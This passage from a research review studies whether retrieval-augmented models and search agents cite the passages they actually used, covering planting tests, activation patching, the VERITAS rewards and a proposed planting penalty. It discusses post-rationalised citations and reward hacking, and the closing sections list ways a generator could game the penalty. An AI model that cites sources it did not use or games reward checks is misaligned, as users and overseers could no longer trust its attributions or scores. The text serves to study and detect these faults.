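| A altered to name Hamburg: probability of "Hamburg" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The first two rows, which determine the leave-one-out score, are identical for the two trained generators. The other three separate them. A developer could build these comparisons into the following procedure:

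1. Before training, choose at least one test that will stay out of the reward and out of the choice between versions of the model. Altering a fact, as in step 5, is a good candidate.
2. If the reward or the test uses a checker, compare the checker with human labels on a sample of the system's own questions and answers. Repeat this on answers from the trained generator, whose style may have changed.
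3. After training, report both probabilities behind any difference. If the answer is no more probable with the passages and much less probable without them, the gain needs further tests.
4. Delete passages that the generator did not cite, and replace cited passages with irrelevant ones of similar length. A real gain should survive the replacement, and deleting an irrelevant passage should have little effect.
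5. Alter a fact in the cited passage and check whether the answer follows. Use invented or obscure facts as well as famous ones, so that memory cannot supply the original answer.
6. Score the new answers with a frozen copy of the original generator. If the gain remains, it comes at least partly from the text, for example from added document numbers or dates. If it disappears, it comes from a change in the generator's probabilities, and steps 4 and 5 can show whether that change is real reliance.
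7. Compare accuracy, answer length, copying and refusals with their values before training. A large change in any of them may explain the gain.
8. Train a control model on the same rewards, shuffled among the answers to each question, with several random seeds for both versions. As with random rationales, a gain that also appears in the control does not come from the content of the score.
9. Have people read the answers whose scores rose most, where any gaming should be easiest to find, along with a random sample.

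## Does training make citations name the passages the model used?

Altering a fact in a passage can show whether an answer depends on the passage, but not how the generator chose which passage to cite. If the generator produces its answer in one way and chooses its citation in another, it may cite a passage it didn't use. Most search agents learn from a reward for correct answers, which doesn't measure citations. They might still learn to cite more faithfully if careful reading improves both answers and citations.

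### How a correct citation can be unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a generator may post-rationalise by citing passages just because they share words with its answer. If "Berlin" came from memory, the generator could cite passage A, which names the capital, or passage C, about the city's nightlife. A checker could catch the citation of C, but the citation of A is correct even though the generator didn't use A to produce the answer.

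They also give two conditions that every faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited passage, the generator should change its statement or arrive at the same statement another way. If someone adds irrelevant material to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

Their experiment tests the second condition. Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for RAG, answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and added the Nixon passage to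 its two earlier citations.

| Where the phrase was planted | Answers that repeated the statement | Share of these citing the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 936 | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 476 | 57% |
| A passage cited for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), adds a check on whether the planted passages could have supplied the answer. The model reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases when given only the planted passage it had cited, and in 30% to about 40% when given the passages it had originally cited. Most planted passages therefore probably did not contain the claim. But the second figure is also low, so the model's wording must vary a good deal with the prompt, which makes the comparison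 imprecise.

### The missing control

A model might have cited some of these passages even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the experiment with a control and subtracted one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could be cited only in place of the original source. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence. After the second run, they found the sentence most similar to the original and checked its citation.

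In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The control made little difference to two of the three versions of the test. In one, the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. Removing them restores the original prompt, and because the model always picks its most probable next token, it repeats its original answer and the control rate is zero. In the other, the words go into a passage from another question. This control required new runs, in which the models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

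The control is especially important when the passage is already cited for another sentence and the scorer counts citations anywhere in the answer. Without planting, the base model cited such passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. The rate after planting was 79% to 90%, which would look like severe post-rationalisation without the control. Checking only the matching sentence gave an attributable rate of 11% to 20%.

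Wallat and colleagues also checked the citation for the matching statement, so this error does not explain their 55%. Their rates are high partly because they discarded answers that no longer contained the statement. Counting those answers as cases where the citation had not moved would lower the 57% to 39%. Allowing several citations per statement probably raised the figure too.

### Four models with one base

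Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from that model. Reinforcement learning trained all three to alternate between reasoning and searching, rewarding correct final answers. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search. Because the agents share a base model, differences in their citations should come from training.

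Each model received the same prompt and, for each question, the same five passages retrieved by BM25. The questions came from four datasets, with 499 from Natural Questions and 500 from each of the others. The table shows the study's main measure, the attributable rate for words planted in an uncited passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
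| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's rate on Wikipedia questions as about one citation in seven. That figure fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven.

Training on correct answers did not noticeably improve the citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the base model, but none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, but the evidence that it became worse is weak, because only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was significant, and it lost significance under two other ways of running or scoring the test.

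The samples gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, 7 points is half the base model's rate, so the study could easily have missed a fall of a third. On RAGTruth, the base rate is 2.9%, so no improvement could have reached 7 points. The confidence intervals are more useful there because they rule out a fall of more than 0.7 points for any agent.

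Giving every model the same passages makes the comparison fair, but it removes the searching the agents had learned to do. An agent that keeps searching until it finds a clear source might cite more faithfully than it does with five passages it did not choose. The unfamiliar format may also explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Each rate covers only the questions that a model answered in the required format, so the models were graded on slightly different sets of questions.

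Khan and Bhuyan also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they cannot tell whether R-Search's higher rate comes from the reinforcement learning or the data.

### Does a moved citation show that the answer came from memory?

A moved citation shows that a few matching words can change which passage the generator names. But the generator may still have taken its answer from the original source. Suppose that it either uses passage A or answers from memory, and that it chooses its citation either by what the passages state or by matching words:

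| Source of the answer | How the generator chooses its citation | Citation after planting | Original citation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | By what the passages state | Stays | Faithful |
| Passage A | By matching words | Moves | Faithful |
| Memory | By what the passages state | Stays | Unfaithful |
| Memory | By matching words | Moves | Unfaithful |

A citation's faithfulness depends on the first column, but the second column determines whether it moves. In the second row, the original citation meets Wallat and colleagues' definition because A supports the statement and influenced it, even though the generator would have cited another passage containing the same words. In the third row, the generator post-rationalises but still passes the test. The planting test is therefore better evidence of how generators choose citations than of how often their ordinary citations are unfaithful.

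Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could instead be following the prompt's instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted passage now contains some of the claim's words. In the Joker example, the plot summary already mentioned the Joker, and the planted words supplied much of the rest. They did not check by hand how often this happened. They also planted every phrase at the end of a passage, where a model may pay it more attention.

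Abbas and colleagues come closer to testing where an answer came from, because they change a fact in every passage that contains it. Their models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's study. It still gave the original value in 8.2% of the answers they could classify, and all 35 answers with the original value carried a citation. Across six models, the share of answers giving the original value ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. The four larger models cited claims from memory about as often as claims from the passages.

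Their test has its own weakness, which is that the result depends partly on how plausible the edit is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept the original in only 4.6% of cases when the false date was within five years of the true one, compared with 16.3% when the dates were 120 to 200 years apart. Neither study ran both tests on the same answers, so it is unknown whether the answers that come from memory are also the ones whose citations move.

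### What happens inside the model

Looking inside the model could show whether it cites by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss traced what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with one short document. When the document was relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda."), the model tended to write an opening bracket after "Kampala" to start a citation. When the document was an unrelated sentence of the same form, it tended to write a full stop instead.

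Their method, activation patching, copies the internal activity at one point in the model from one run into the other. Write L for the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. The effect of a patch is

score = ( L patched − L unrelated ) / ( L relevant − L unrelated )

If L is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after the patch, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching that point restores half of the effect.

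The first layer enriches the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and later activity at "Uganda" in the question reflects the match. Changing the activity at that one word could restore or remove the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. Attention heads in the middle layers then add further signals. Disrupting one of these heads removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no head could produce a citation by itself.

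Activity at the answer word was not among the most decisive points for citation, although the late layers gather the earlier signals there. It should have mattered most if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. The researchers conclude that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites. Their interventions support this, since strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

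These results make word matching a more plausible explanation for the moved citations but do not confirm it, because the match inside Llama was on a name from the question, while the planting test copies words from the answer. The main experiments also concern whether to cite a single document, not which of several to name. When van Dort and Heuss applied the same 20% increase to HotpotQA, which has several documents per question, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

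The unrelated documents were also about other subjects, and none mentioned Uganda without naming its capital. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model checks that a document answers the question or only matches the name "Uganda". The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, which they would need to do to show that answering and citing are separate.

### VERITAS: rewarding faithful reasoning

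Search agents also write out their reasoning between searches, and a reward for correct answers leaves faults there too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined three links in this text:

- Think-search: does each search query follow from the reasoning before it?
- Information-think: does the reasoning after a search take account of the results?
- Think-answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

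The second link was the weakest in Search-R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found that Search-R1's reasoning took account of the search results 68.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA. When asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, for example, the agent retrieved a page that named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents, but then wrote that it had no information about the husband. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting scored only about 24% on both datasets, often because it went straight to the next query without discussing the results.

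Xu, Wu and colleagues did not test the models before training, so they cannot show that training caused these faults. Their measures also compare pieces of text, so a judge can see whether the reasoning mentions a passage but not whether the passage influenced the answer.

They then trained an agent with rewards for two of the links, a method they call VERITAS. They left out think-search because existing agents already did well on it. The reward is

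R = exact match + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

The information-think score came from a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned on 24,000 verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The think-answer score checked whether the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. These are the averages over seven question sets:

| Training | Exact answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
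| Adding the information-think reward | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Adding both rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |
| Information-think reward from the first step | 43.3% | 76.6% | – |

The same Qwen model supplied the information-think reward and graded the results, so the rise from 60.8% to 69.7% is weak evidence of better reasoning. One researcher labelled 100 examples, and 91 of the labels matched Qwen's. But those examples came from Search-R1, so they do not show whether the new agent had learned to exploit Qwen's mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have been a more independent judge, graded only the existing agents.

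The agent trained on information-think alone provides better evidence. Its think-answer score, which was not part of its reward, also rose overall but fell on TriviaQA and PopQA. The agent answered slightly more questions correctly.

In the second and third rows, the researchers first rewarded the agent only for correct answers and phased in the other rewards later. Using the information-think reward from the start gave the highest faithfulness score but fewer correct answers, which Xu, Wu and colleagues call reward hacking. This is plausible, because the judge is told to check only whether the reasoning considers the retrieved information, and an agent could pass that check by restating the information before answering from memory. But accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's, so the result could also be a real trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy.

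*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward that needs no judge. It compares how probable the agent's next reasoning and query are when the search results are visible and when they are hidden. This tests whether the text depends on the results, but as with the gap in CTRL-RAG, the score can also rise because the text becomes less probable when the results are hidden.

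### A penalty for following planted words

VERITAS does not train citations. SelfCite and Proof-of-Use do, but neither study tested whether planted words could change which passages the model cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, though they have not yet trained a model this way. After the generator answers, software would plant words from the answer in an uncited passage, run the generator again and penalise it if the citation switches to that passage. This needs no judge and would discourage the model from citing a passage just because it contains the answer's words, which a support reward allows.

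A generator could avoid the penalty without citing more faithfully. If it always cited passage 1, the words would be planted in a different passage and the citation would never move there. Adding a support reward would discourage this only when passage 1 does not support the answer. Retrievers usually put their best passage first, so passage 1 often will support it. In 37% of the Natural Questions examples, all five passages came from the same document. A generator could also refuse to answer, which leaves no citation to test. If the format allowed several citations, it could cite every passage, leaving no uncited passage to plant the words in. *To Answer or to Abstain* penalises irrelevant citations, which would discourage citing every passage.

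The generator could also learn to recognise the planted text, which is always four words at the end of a passage and often an incomplete sentence. It could then avoid the penalty by ignoring the last few words of each passage, even if it still matched words everywhere else. Larger models may be better at recognising planted text. When Abbas and colleagues changed facts in the passages, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false value and the original and objected to the source in 25.7% of cases, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so once. Complete sentences planted in random places would be harder to detect, but a complete sentence that repeats the claim also supports it, so citing it would not be an error.

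The proposal also leaves open which of the two answers to penalise. Penalising the second would directly discourage the generator from following the words, whereas penalising only the first could teach it to choose wording that is less likely to mislead it in the second answer, without changing how it picks its sources.

Even if the penalty worked as intended, it would not prevent post-rationalisation. A generator that answers from memory would learn to choose its citation by what the passages state. The citation would then not change after planting, so the test could no longer detect the problem.

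Two further tests would close some of these gaps. The software could swap the positions of the cited passage and another one, then check that the citation still points to the same content. A generator that always cites passage 1 would fail this test. The software could also change the fact in every passage that states it, and penalise the generator if it repeats the original answer and still cites one of those passages.

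The generator would then need an alternative to citing a passage when it answers from memory, and Wallat and colleagues suggest letting it name "model memory" as the source. The reward would have to allow this only when changing the passages does not change the answer. Otherwise, the generator could avoid every penalty for false citations by always naming "model memory".
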